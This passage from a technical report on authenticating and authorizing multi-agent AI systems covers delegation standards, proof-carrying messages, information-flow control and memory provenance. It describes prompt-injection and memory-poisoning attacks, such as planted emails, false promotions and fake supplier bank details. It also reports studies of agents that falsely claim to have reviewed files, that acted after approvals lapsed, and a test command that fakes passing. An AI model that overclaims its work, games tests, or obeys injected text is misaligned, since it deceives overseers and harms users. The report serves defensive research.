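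Some tasks don't fit the pattern. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), Justin Richer argued that crossing a boundary often expands rights within a limited scope. For example, the payments agent can instruct the bank, but the support agent can't. A narrowing token can limit what the support agent may request, but the payments agent then uses its own authority to instruct the bank.

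If another company runs the billing agent and issued its authority, the delegation chain crosses between companies, and the payments agent must also decide whether to trust the other company's keys. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* notes that the two companies generally have no agreement covering the interaction.

### Where the standards stand

As of December 2026, the methods for authenticating programs are mature, but the standards for applying them to chains of agents are still drafts. People disagree about how much new technology is needed.

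*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes applying existing workload identity and OAuth standards to agents, in a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* reports that the draft's March version gives each agent exactly one workload identifier and rejects fixed API keys as a form of identity. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account by people behind the draft, argues that the standards already exist but still need to be put together. AIMS began as a personal proposal, but Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, now lists it among the work of the IETF's workload identity group.

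Others want larger changes. Flanagan describes two proposals that are both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other, by Dick Hardt, is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, another standards body. The IETF's OAuth group is also reconsidering some of its assumptions. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that the group held a series of meetings in September on questions that include software acting with less human involvement.

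At an IETF meeting in July, participants favoured forming a group on agent communication by 154 to 51 in a non-binding show of hands, but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. The proposal left identity to the workload identity and OAuth groups. Stephen Farrell objected that the authorization information agents would pass around is very complicated, and that nobody had shown they could handle it safely. Naveed Ihsanullah pointed out that credentials expire, and asked where a lasting record of the agent's owner would come from. An investigator may not be able to tell from an expired certificate for "billing agent" who was responsible for the agent.

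The IETF has been slower to take up delegation records. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, proposed a session on recording who started an action and under what authority. The IETF declined the request in July, but a session took place at its next meeting, in San Francisco (IETF, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). In the meantime, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, published a design in which users, agents and services each record their own part. In their example, a user asks for a cheap flight, three agents handle the request, and the user gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user can't tell which agent was at fault.

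A2A lets an agent pause a task and ask for permission, and the request can pass back along the chain of agents to a person. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A deliberately doesn't define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, so the companies using it have to settle these questions themselves. NIST warns that people who are asked too often start clicking "allow" without reading, so even a properly recorded approval may be weak evidence that the person considered the request.

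NIST's work is at an early stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate existing identity standards on agents. NIST was still asking basic questions, such as how a company might identify its agents and what information that requires. It discussed the responses in *Back to the Future* in August and published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project does not currently aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources, which are the hardest to identify.

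### Does every agent need a name?

Flanagan (2026) worries in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents will expose the people who use them. Different services could use the same identifier to link a person's activities. Requests to agents can also reveal more than web browsing does. Visits to airline websites suggest that someone may want to travel, but her instructions to an agent might reveal that she has a medical condition and is going to a job interview without her employer's knowledge. A delegation chain could carry her name to every service involved, along with a signature that proves the connection.

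Flanagan also offers a partial reply, that a service can verify an agent's authority without learning who granted it. The payments agent needs to know that an authorised manager approved the refund, but it may not need Alice's name. Jones and colleagues recommend putting as little personal data in tokens as possible, and allow anonymous or pseudonymous users. An authorization server can give each service a different pseudonym for Alice and keep a private record of who she is in case of a dispute.

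*Selective disclosure* can hide other details. The issuer signs a digest of each statement combined with a random value, so nobody can guess the statement from the digest. The holder reveals only the statements a receiver needs, and the receiver checks them against the signed digests. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) proposes this for Agent Cards, so that an agent doesn't have to show all its capabilities to everyone.

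The objection is weaker inside a single company, where Alice acts as an employee and auditors have good reason to know her name. On the open web, pseudonyms help only if other details don't identify her, and two services could still match an order number or an unusual request. Token exchange also shows the authorization server which services Alice's agents contact, even if those services never receive her name. Macaroons and Biscuit reveal less to the issuer, because agents can pass on a narrower token without contacting it.

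## If the sender is certain, should its message be believed or obeyed?

Suppose every check in the payments agent's harness succeeds, confirming that the support agent sent this message, unaltered, a second ago. The payments agent still has to decide whether to believe the message and whether to carry out the request in it. These decisions need different evidence, because a sender can be right about the facts without having the authority to order a refund.

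Two papers from October 2026 address this gap. Zhu and colleagues tested how models respond to claims from authenticated sources, and Ghosh designed messages that include evidence for their claims.

### Who can deliver, authorise and execute

Zhu and colleagues separate three structures in a multi-agent system:

- *Communication*: who can deliver messages to whom.
- *Authorisation*: which sets of signers can together approve an action.
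- *Execution*: who can ask a tool to carry out the action, and whether the tool checks the approval first.

The payments agent, for example, can request a payment it isn't allowed to approve. Before the tool pays, ordinary code checks that the signatures cover this exact action and are recent enough, and that the signers include everyone in at least one approved set. Two signatures from the same signer count as one.

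The *authority cut* is the size of the smallest set of signers that can approve an action:

authority cut = min |Q|, where Q is any set of signers that can approve the action

If Alice's signature alone is enough to approve a refund, an attacker who controls her key can produce a valid approval for a refund she never approved. The attacker would need to control two keys if any two of three managers had to sign.

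The cut doesn't measure how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose an attacker has an independent 5% chance of compromising each manager. If only Alice can approve refunds, the chance of a false approval is 5%. If any one of the three managers can approve them, the chance is 14%, although the cut is still one. If two of the three must sign, the chance falls to 0.7%.

The benefit of a larger cut depends on the signers being independent, which Zhu and colleagues assume. Three reviewing agents that run on the same model and read the same poisoned email may all sign the same false claim, so a two-of-three rule among them could protect much less than the cut suggests. Zhu and colleagues also assume that honest signers never sign an unsupported false claim, which is a strong assumption for language models.

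In experiments on four models, the route a message took mattered little if its text stayed the same. None of 27 comparisons showed a clear change of 10 percentage points or more. When relays could rewrite the message, the route mattered for some models. In one authorisation setting, GPT-5.4 executed actions based on false claims 33 percentage points less often with one route than with another, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 17 points less often. Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick showed no clear difference.

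### How models respond to a verified source

To test reliance on authentication, Zhu and colleagues wrote pairs of tasks, each pair built around one claim, such as that an expense had been approved. The official record, which the model couldn't see, supported the claim in one task and contradicted it in the other. The model could act on the claim, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

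The models acted on false claims more often when the claims came with authenticated delegation (a verified source with delegated authority) than when they were unsigned. The increase was 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 to 38 for Nemotron. Both models also acted on true claims more often, by similar amounts, and the gap between true and false claims never exceeded 4.2 points in either direction.

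The gap is small because both tasks in a pair showed the model the same text, which left it no way to tell them apart. The experiment measures how much models rely on authentication. Whether they rely on it too much depends on how often authenticated claims are false, and in this experiment half of them were. A company whose approvals system signs one false approval in 10,000 would want its payments agent to act on the signature. The evidence is also thin, because the study had 24 tasks and only two models passed its validity checks.

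Since this test combined a verified identity with a grant of authority, it can't show what identity does alone. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried different labels in a separate study of 60 tasks. The table shows how often each model chose to act on a false claim:

| Label on the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
| Wording that asserts authority | 0% | 50.0% | 98.3% |
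| Verified identity, no authority to approve | 0% | 0% | 98.3% |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope source information | 0% | 0% | 46.7% |
| Irrelevant metadata | 0% | 83.3% | 95.0% |

A verified identity made no difference to Claude, which never acted, or to Llama, which almost always did. Nemotron stopped acting on both false and true claims, so it became more cautious but no more accurate. It may have stopped because the verified name came without authority. However, the metadata, which was supposed to have no effect, raised Nemotron's rate to 83.3%, so the label's meaning may not be the cause.

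Labels also affect which peers a model agrees with, and an attacker can write such labels without forging a signature. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers. The models switched to that answer in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no label, 19.6% when they were labelled "safety-aligned", and 6.2% when they were labelled as not safety-aligned. Even when the peers were divided into meaningless blue and green groups, models followed the other colour's majority only 4.2% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the effects of group membership.

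### What the tool gate adds

A model can't check a signature by reading a description of it. In another study, Zhu and colleagues gave each of four models 240 cases in which the claim was false and the proof invalid. Nemotron requested the action in 52.1% of these cases, Llama in 54.2%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8%, and Claude in none. The tool executed none of the requests.

That zero was guaranteed because the tool's code rejects every invalid proof. The request rates are more informative because they show how often the models would have acted wrongly without that check. Models did respond to one defect that can be visible in the text, the replay of an old proof, which reduced requests by 73 points for GPT-5.4, 40 for Claude and 33 for Nemotron, but only 3 for Llama.

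The gate can't detect a false claim that has enough valid signatures. When the rule required one signature, Claude requested the action on none of the false claims when the signer was honest and on 40% when the signer was compromised. When the rule required two particular signers, compromising one had no effect, and compromising both raised the rate to 33%. The authority cut limits which proofs an attacker can construct, but it doesn't predict what a model will request. Unlike Claude, Nemotron requested the action in 40–50% of cases even when no signer was compromised.

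Stricter rules can also block legitimate work. Under a two-of-three rule, Claude acted on only 0.8% of true claims.

A further study tested whether the system would act on false claims. It acted on none when too few signers were compromised and on all when enough were. The study used only Llama, because Zhu and colleagues had selected models partly for behaving as expected in a pilot. The result therefore confirms that the mechanism works as designed but provides little evidence about other models. All the tasks were synthetic, so these rates don't estimate how often such failures occur in real companies.

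### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

An agent can report something false without being hijacked. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, then compared their reports with logs of what they had opened. The test leniently counted a file as read if a single line unique to it reached the agent. Agents still skipped at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report claimed a full review or did not mention the skipped files.

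The false reports concealed real failures. Agents that wrongly claimed to have done a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Mistakes can also pass from one agent to the next. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic as acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

The logs exposed these errors because the agents had not written the logs themselves. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies the same idea while an agent is running. The program that executes the tools signs a receipt for each call, and a checker compares the receipts with the model's output. If the output reports five search results but the receipt records three, the checker flags the mismatch. Ghosh points out that these receipts use message authentication codes, so a payments agent at another company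 couldn't check them without the secret key.

### How a message can carry its own evidence

Ghosh's protocol, *Proof-Carrying Messages* (PCM), attaches such evidence to the message. Its signing service holds all the keys, decides which tool calls to allow, and keeps a log that the agents cannot write to. In the refund example, it works like this:

1. The support agent asks the signing service for permission to request refunds on order 81. The service records the request, shows Alice the terms and records her answer.
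2. When the agent needs a tool, the service records its decision to allow or refuse the call. For important calls, a separate program runs the tool and reports the result to the service itself.
3. The support agent writes its message to the payments agent, requesting a $120 refund and claiming that Alice approved it. It attaches the relevant records from the log, with proof that they are in it.
4. The signing service adds a time and a nonce, and signs the whole message in the support agent's name. It refuses to sign in any other agent's name.
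5. The payments agent's harness checks the signature, the recipient, the nonce and the attached records. It already has the service's public key, so it can do this without contacting anyone.

The signing service signs the claim without checking whether it is true. The harness checks that, using the records. Unlike *Notarized Agents*, PCM doesn't need receipts from the services an agent calls, but the receiver has to trust the sender's signing service instead.

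### Proving that a record is in the log

The log is a *Merkle tree*, which combines the digests of all its records into one short value, the root. The signing service signs the root, and anyone who has that signed root can check a single record without seeing the others. PCM's log follows the format described by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, which website certificates use. The following tree, adapted from their example, has seven records:

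```
               root
            /        \
          k            l
        /   \        /   \
       g     h      i     j
      / \   / \    / \    |
     a   b c   d  e   f   |
     1   2 3   4  5   6   7
```

The letters a to f, and j, are the digests of the seven records. Every other letter is the digest of the two values below it. If Alice's approval is record 4, its *inclusion proof* consists of c, g and l. The harness uses it as follows:

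1. It hashes the approval record to get d.
2. It hashes c and d together to get h.
3. It hashes g and h together to get k.
4. It hashes k and l together to get the root, and compares this with the signed root.

If the support agent changed $12 to $120 in the record, d would change, and so would every value above it. The proof stays short as the log grows. A log with a million records needs only 20 digests per proof.

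A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only added records since an earlier time. When the log above had four records, its root was k. To show that the seven-record log still contains the same first four records, the service only has to supply l, because hashing k and l together gives the new root.

A dishonest log operator could show different histories to different readers. Laurie and colleagues therefore treat a log as a trusted third party. PCM can also require signatures from *witnesses*, independent parties that sign a new root only if it is consistent with every root they have seen.

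An inclusion proof shows only that a record is in the log. The harness still has to check who supplied the record's content and whether that content supports the claim.

### Proven, unproven and failed

PCM gives each claim one of three results:

| Result | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proven | A valid record from a party other than the agent supports the claim | Alice's recorded answer approves this exact request |
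| Unproven | The evidence is missing, inconclusive or only the agent's own report | The support agent ran a test itself and reported that it passed |
| Failed | The claim is malformed, or the evidence is invalid or doesn't support it | Alice approved different terms |

The harness must reject a message if any claim in it fails its check. If no claim fails but one is unproven, the harness should treat that claim as the sender's word. Without a separate result for unproven claims, the harness would have to either accept a claim with no evidence or treat an honest sender that lacks evidence as a liar.

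The signing service, not the agent, records who reported each result, so an agent can't prove a claim by writing "independently verified" in its own report.

Connecting a record to a claim is hard because agents choose the names of their own tool calls. An agent could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a call that reads a file, then ask Alice to approve the call. If she did, an early draft of PCM would have accepted the claim that Alice approved "refund-81-approved". The current version requires linked records of Alice's answer, the request she answered, and the tool call that request was about. Before using the approval for a refund, the harness must also confirm that the approval covers the refund in the message.

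Test results can be misleading in a similar way. The command `pytest || true` reports success whether or not the tests pass, so PCM accepts only plain commands from a fixed list. Even then, "proven" means only that the command ran and reported success. An agent that can edit the test settings may have configured the command to run no useful tests.

PCM handles permission to act separately, using the kind of narrowing delegation described earlier. A person must approve the exact terms of the first grant. If someone hijacks the support agent during the hour that Alice's $200 grant lasts, the agent can still request $200 that the customer isn't owed, and the payments agent can obey. This version of PCM has no way to revoke a grant early, so Alice can't stop this one, but every grant expires within 24 hours.

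### How many lies does PCM catch?

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real runs of the software, in which tests passed or failed, programs wrote files and people approved or refused requests. Of the messages, 712 contained lies of 16 kinds, including invented events, altered records, replayed messages and widened permissions. Of those 712, PCM rejected 626, marked 76 as unproven and accepted 10.

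He ran the same messages through models of six deployed protocols. Some of the protocols check who sent a message. SCITT checks whether signed statements are in a log, while AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent check signed permissions for purchases.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with a signed Agent Card | 712 |
| uAgents signed messages | 702 |
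| HTTP Message Signatures with replay checks | 682 |
| SCITT log receipts | 550 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | 509 |
| AP2 payment permissions | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and HTTP Message Signatures together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

The SCITT result shows why a log isn't enough. SCITT has no rule that connects a record to a claim, so a sender can attach a genuine record of one event to a false claim about another.

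The comparison favours PCM in several ways. Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the kinds of lie and modelled its rivals from their specifications instead of running their software. He also added the rivals after seeing PCM's results. Of the 712 lies, 450 were about tests, websites or files, which payment permissions don't cover. AP2 did much better on lies about approvals, catching 132 of 153.

Ghosh also improved PCM using the benchmark itself. In the first full run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, including some that used an approval for a smaller refund. He fixed several flaws, added messages to test the fixes and ran the benchmark again. The final figure of 10 therefore doesn't show how well PCM would handle kinds of lies he hadn't thought of.

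He reports that PCM missed some of the goals he set in advance. It was supposed to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had independent evidence, but it proved 76 of 78 (97%). In the other two cases, PCM wrongly rejected an agent's true claim to have reached a website because the site had returned a "page not found" error. It also rejected 18 of 35 true messages that used unusual formats, such as 12000.0 instead of 12000. PCM met his other two goals. Claims backed only by the agent's own report stayed unproven, and two separately written checkers agreed on every message.

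The overall acceptance rate of 1.4% depends on the mix of lies in the benchmark, and an attacker can choose the kind that gets accepted. All 10 accepted lies used *stale evidence*, a genuine record of something that later events had undone. PCM caught none of the lies whose only flaw was stale evidence.

### When the evidence is real but out of date

In five of the accepted lies, a set of tests passed, the code changed, the tests failed, and the sender presented the earlier pass. In the other five, a program wrote a file twice and the sender presented the first version. The nonce didn't help, because the sender put old evidence in a new message. Inclusion proofs didn't help either, because the sender chooses which records to attach and can leave out the later failure.

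A receiver can reduce the risk by refusing old evidence or by checking its copy of a file against the recorded digest. For a later version, Ghosh proposes attaching every record from the claimed event up to signing, linked so that the sender can't leave any out. This would add about a kilobyte per record and reveal a later failure in the same agent's log, but not a change made by another program.

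Approvals can go out of date in the same way. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) examined 17 security advisories for three AI agent products. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the product kept using the approval after something relevant had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

He also tested whether agents would notice such changes. The agents could make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and their instructions told them so. In 36 runs per model, the approval or one of those conditions changed partway through. The table shows in how many of the 36 runs each agent completed the task without valid authority:

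| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |

Without a signal, agents had no way to detect 22 of the 36 changes. They could have found the other 14 by looking again, but GPT still went ahead in 8 of those cases and Sonnet in 9. The status tool helped only agents that checked it, which GPT did after the change in 34 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Gemma in 6.

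Even a careful agent can check Alice's approval just before she withdraws it. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the service that carries out the action therefore also checks the approval, in the same indivisible operation. If Alice withdraws her approval for a refund, the withdrawal takes effect either before the payment, which then fails, or after it. The design blocked every unauthorised action in his tests, as it is guaranteed to do if the service has the right rules and every action goes through it.

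The service also has to check that a single approval meets all the conditions. Suppose Alice approves a refund on order 81, and someone then changes the order. A colleague approves a refund on the new version but later withdraws that approval. If the code checks separately for an active approval and for one that matches the current order, Alice's approval passes the first check and the colleague's passes the second, although nobody currently approves a refund on the changed order.

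If different services handle approvals and payments, they can't easily combine the two into one indivisible operation. The approvals service can instead issue a short-lived, single-use permit for this exact payment. If Alice withdraws her approval after the service issues the permit, the payment can still go through until the permit expires. Shorter lifetimes reduce this risk but block more legitimate actions. In tests on cloud servers, about 3–5% of actions on separate targets failed to finish within 100 milliseconds, and less than 1% failed to finish within 300 milliseconds.

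### When the signer is compromised

All these checks depend on signers the receiver has decided to trust. In PCM, one key signs the messages, the permissions and the log. Anyone who steals that key can invent an approval from Alice, put it in a fabricated log and send it in the support agent's name. Witnesses may expose the fabricated log, but they don't sign messages or permissions.

A signing service can also record something false even if nothing has been stolen. PCM's checker uses the name in the record to identify what kind of tool ran. If the program that runs the tools recorded a successful web request under the name of the command-line tool, the record could serve as proof that tests had passed. Ghosh's rules forbid such misleading names, but the receiver can't check whether the program follows them.

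PCM has an authority cut of one by the measure Zhu and colleagues use. Requiring approvals from both Alice and a second manager doesn't change this, because the same service records both approvals and could forge them. To raise the cut to two, the payments agent would need evidence from two separately controlled signers. For example, Alice could sign the approval on her own device while the signing service recorded it. An attacker would then have to compromise both the device and the service, provided that the device showed Alice the real terms and the payments agent's harness checked both signatures.

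## What happens to a speaker's name when messages are paraphrased, summarised or stored?

Agents mostly pass on their own versions of what they read. A signature covers the exact characters of a message, so if the support agent rewords Alice's approval, her signature no longer matches, even if the meaning is the same.

The support agent's harness could still attribute the new sentence to Alice if it could identify which text in the context the sentence came from. A programmer can trace a field that an ordinary program copies from one record to another. But a language model computes each word from its whole context, so a customer's email can change how the model reports Alice's decision even if none of the email's wording appears in the report. A hash chain can prove what text the model was given, but not which parts it used. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes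 that, for now, a harness can only assume that all of a model's input may have affected its output.

### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, applies this assumption systematically. The harness attaches a label to every piece of data, carries the labels along as the data moves, and checks them before any important action. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe two kinds of label that matter for attribution:

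- *Trust*: a text is trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds is untrusted.
- *Possible writers*: the set of people who could have contributed to a text. Anything derived from two texts takes the union of their sets.

Suppose the support agent reads Alice's approval and the customer's email, then writes to the payments agent:

| Text | Trust | Possible writers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's approval of $120 on order 81 | Trusted | Alice |
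| The customer's email about order 81 | Untrusted | Customer |
| The support agent's message | Untrusted | Alice, customer |

The third row is correct but not very informative, because either person may have influenced the message and the label doesn't show who supplied the $120. The label also leaves out the model, which may have invented the figure.

The untrusted label then spreads, which researchers call *label creep*. Once the payments agent's model has read this message, its whole context is untrusted. If it next reads a genuine approval for order 82, its payment request for that order is untrusted too, and the customer from order 81 becomes a possible writer of the request. A harness that pays only on trusted requests will refuse both refunds, although Alice approved them.

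How agents are arranged affects how fast labels spread. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams of agents sharing tasks of 20 tool calls. Their labels marked sensitive data, but labels for untrusted data combine in the same way. With four sensitive calls, the share of calls labelled sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central coordinator than when agents communicated directly. Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them also reduced the spread, but no arrangement stopped it.

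Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the other labels. On an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed a real influence in 3.9% of episodes. An attacker would look for those misses. The alternative is to keep every input's label and control what each model reads.

### CaMeL: plan first, read later

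CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later system built on it, describes the mechanism:

1. A planning model reads only the trusted user's request and writes a plan as a program in restricted Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an untrusted text, the interpreter asks a second, *quarantined* model to extract it. This model has no tools.
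4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, tagged with its source.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies that check the tags.

Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay a refund that a customer requested by email, if Alice has approved it. The plan extracts an order number from the email, looks up the order in the approvals database and pays the amount recorded there. A command in the email to pay $500 can't add a step, because the plan is already written. The email can still make the quarantined model return the wrong order number, so a policy should check that the order belongs to this customer.

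Separating the two models isn't enough without the tags. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal counterexample in which the plan has the quarantined model answer a stranger's email using the user's private notes. The email contains an instruction to quote the notes. The model follows it, and the notes reach the stranger even though every step of the plan runs as written.

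The tags protect only the values that the policies check. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that changing untrusted data can't affect any value that passes a check for trusted data. In its example, the policy requires an email's subject and body to be trusted but lets the recipient's address come from an untrusted message. Whoever wrote that message therefore chooses where the email goes, even though the proof holds.

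In later tests, CaMeL blocked nearly all attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. *ATrust* (2026) ran it with Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, on AgentDojo, whose tasks cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. At most 0.7% of attacks succeeded in any of the four areas, compared with up to 22.9% without a defence. Under attack, the agent completed 37% of its tasks with CaMeL, compared with 61% without a defence. In travel, it completed only 5%, compared with 51%.

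*Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks on a wider set of agents and kept 31.0% of the useful work. CaMeL kept none of the useful work for three agents that handled GitHub, shopping and daily errands, because the planner couldn't plan those tasks fully in advance. The same problem arises in customer support when the next step depends on what the customer wrote. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to teams of agents and provides a benchmark for them.

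### FIDES: hide what would spoil the context

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the planning model keep deciding as it goes. The harness shows it any tool result whose label is no worse than that of its current context. It puts everything else in variables and shows the model only their names. The support agent's model would see Alice's approval in full and the customer's email as something like `#email_0.body`. It can then do three things with the variable:

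- pass it to a tool unread, for example to forward the email;
- have a quarantined model answer a question about it, and limit the answer to a fixed form such as yes or no;
- open it, after which the context is untrusted and the harness blocks actions that require a trusted one.

A policy may let the planning model see a yes or no from the quarantined model, because the answer is too short to contain a planted command. But if the question is whether a customer qualifies for a refund, an email that misleads the quarantined model into answering yes still results in a refund.

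On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks switched off. With the checks on, none succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding text in variables recovers some of the work that the checks would otherwise block. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

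| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Many of the banking failures were intended, because those tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file that an attacker could have edited. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

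FIDES tracks text that flows into an action but not influence on which action the agent chooses. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because stricter tracking would forbid too much. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested FIDES-style tracking, which caught 17 of 40 cases in which untrusted text had steered the agent's choices and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases where nothing had flowed. The paper's own tracker, which looks for influence on meaning, caught 37 of the 40 with one false alarm in the 140. But it raised an alarm in all 14 cases where an unrelated source discussed the same topic. *SPA* (2026) uses stricter tracking, giving every step inside a branch the label of the data that decided the branch.

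The comparison with an undefended agent may also be unfair. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, point out that companies usually have a person approve each important action an undefended agent takes. They therefore counted the tasks each agent finished without any approval. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent finished 24.3% of the tasks this way and FIDES finished 50.1%. Their own version, which tells the planning model about the labels and policies, finished 59.1%.

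In that version, the user can also *endorse* a text, which makes it trusted. If an email lists ten harmless jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But the user must then notice anything harmful in the email, and the tests assumed that people would stop every harmful action.

### Hearsay that comes back as knowledge

Speaker labels help only if they outlast the conversation. Many agents save notes for later sessions, and a memory program periodically condenses these into short facts. A claim that a customer made on Monday can appear in the agent's memory on Friday as a fact, with no record of who said it.

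Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested how often this happens. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations. Each pair shared a claim, which came from the user in one conversation and from a source without the authority to make it, such as a document or the assistant's own suggestion, in the other. They tested every combination of seven sets of memory-writing instructions and seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some claims from sources without authority lost the limits that came with their source. The remaining combination avoided the error only by storing none of those claims.

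On average, the memories left out 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, stored 17.8% with too much authority and stored 8.2% correctly. Forcing the models to keep the claim raised the error rate to 55.8%. Also instructing them to record who had made the claim, and how firmly, reduced the rate to 9.9%.

They then gave agents these memories and a task that depended on the claim:

| What the agent received | Acted on unauthorised claims | Acted on authorised claims |
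|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare claim with a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| The claim with the lowest label in the conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

With the bare claim, agents couldn't tell the two cases apart. Naming the source in the text helped only a little, while a separate label for each claim helped a lot. The combined-label rule from the refund example, shown in the last row, stopped nearly all legitimate work along with the attacks. To label individual claims, somebody has to work out where each one came from. Zhan and colleagues had a model do this, and its labels reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero in a full run without reducing useful work. The test didn't include attempts to fool the labelling model.

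Part of the damage comes from how the stored memory is worded. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) planted a casual remark that an employee had been promoted. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, rewrote it every time as a flat statement that she had administrator clearance. A store that kept the original words never did. Five models, most of them now old, granted every request that the false clearance would cover, and adding a forged reference to an official system of record made no difference. When the memory included the words "rumor has it", four of the five granted none of the requests.

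The same thing happened without an attacker. When an employee had been an administrator but lost the role in a session that never reached the memory, the agent still granted about 70% of the requests. Keeping the original wording would preserve any doubts a speaker honestly expressed, but it wouldn't stop a lie told with confidence. A second source helped more, and all three models that Kwon tested made every decision correctly when they could consult a reliable staff directory.

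### Showing labels or enforcing them

Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested labelled memory on recent models. Each ran a simulated back office for 60 sessions, during which outside documents planted false details, such as a new bank account for a supplier. The table shows how often a planted item later caused a wrong action:

| Model | No labels | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by the harness |
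|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The remaining 5% came from a simulated user who approved one bad request in ten. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so real attackers would probably do better against the first two set-ups.

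When there was no attacker, enforcement reduced the share of requests that each model completed correctly without involving the user from 89–100% to 86%. Suppliers do send new bank details by email, and each such fact required one question to the user, whose answer the harness then stored as the user's own statement. Showing labels without enforcing them was worse for the three most cautious models, which completed 70–75%. The memory program merged the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same topic, which made the merged entry untrusted, so the models asked again. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries apart prevented this.

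Labels also made cleanup possible. When Motwani withdrew the malicious documents at the end, no planted items remained in the labelled memories. Without labels, 67–93% of the planted items that the models had saved remained. She didn't measure how much legitimate memory was lost along with the planted items.

When several agents share a memory, the name of the agent that wrote an entry may not show who made the claim in it. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) records the agent that created each entry and every later change, so an investigator can isolate everything one agent wrote. But if the support agent saved the customer's claim in its own words, the record correctly names the support agent as the writer without showing that the claim came from the customer.

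### MemLineage: signed entries with ancestors

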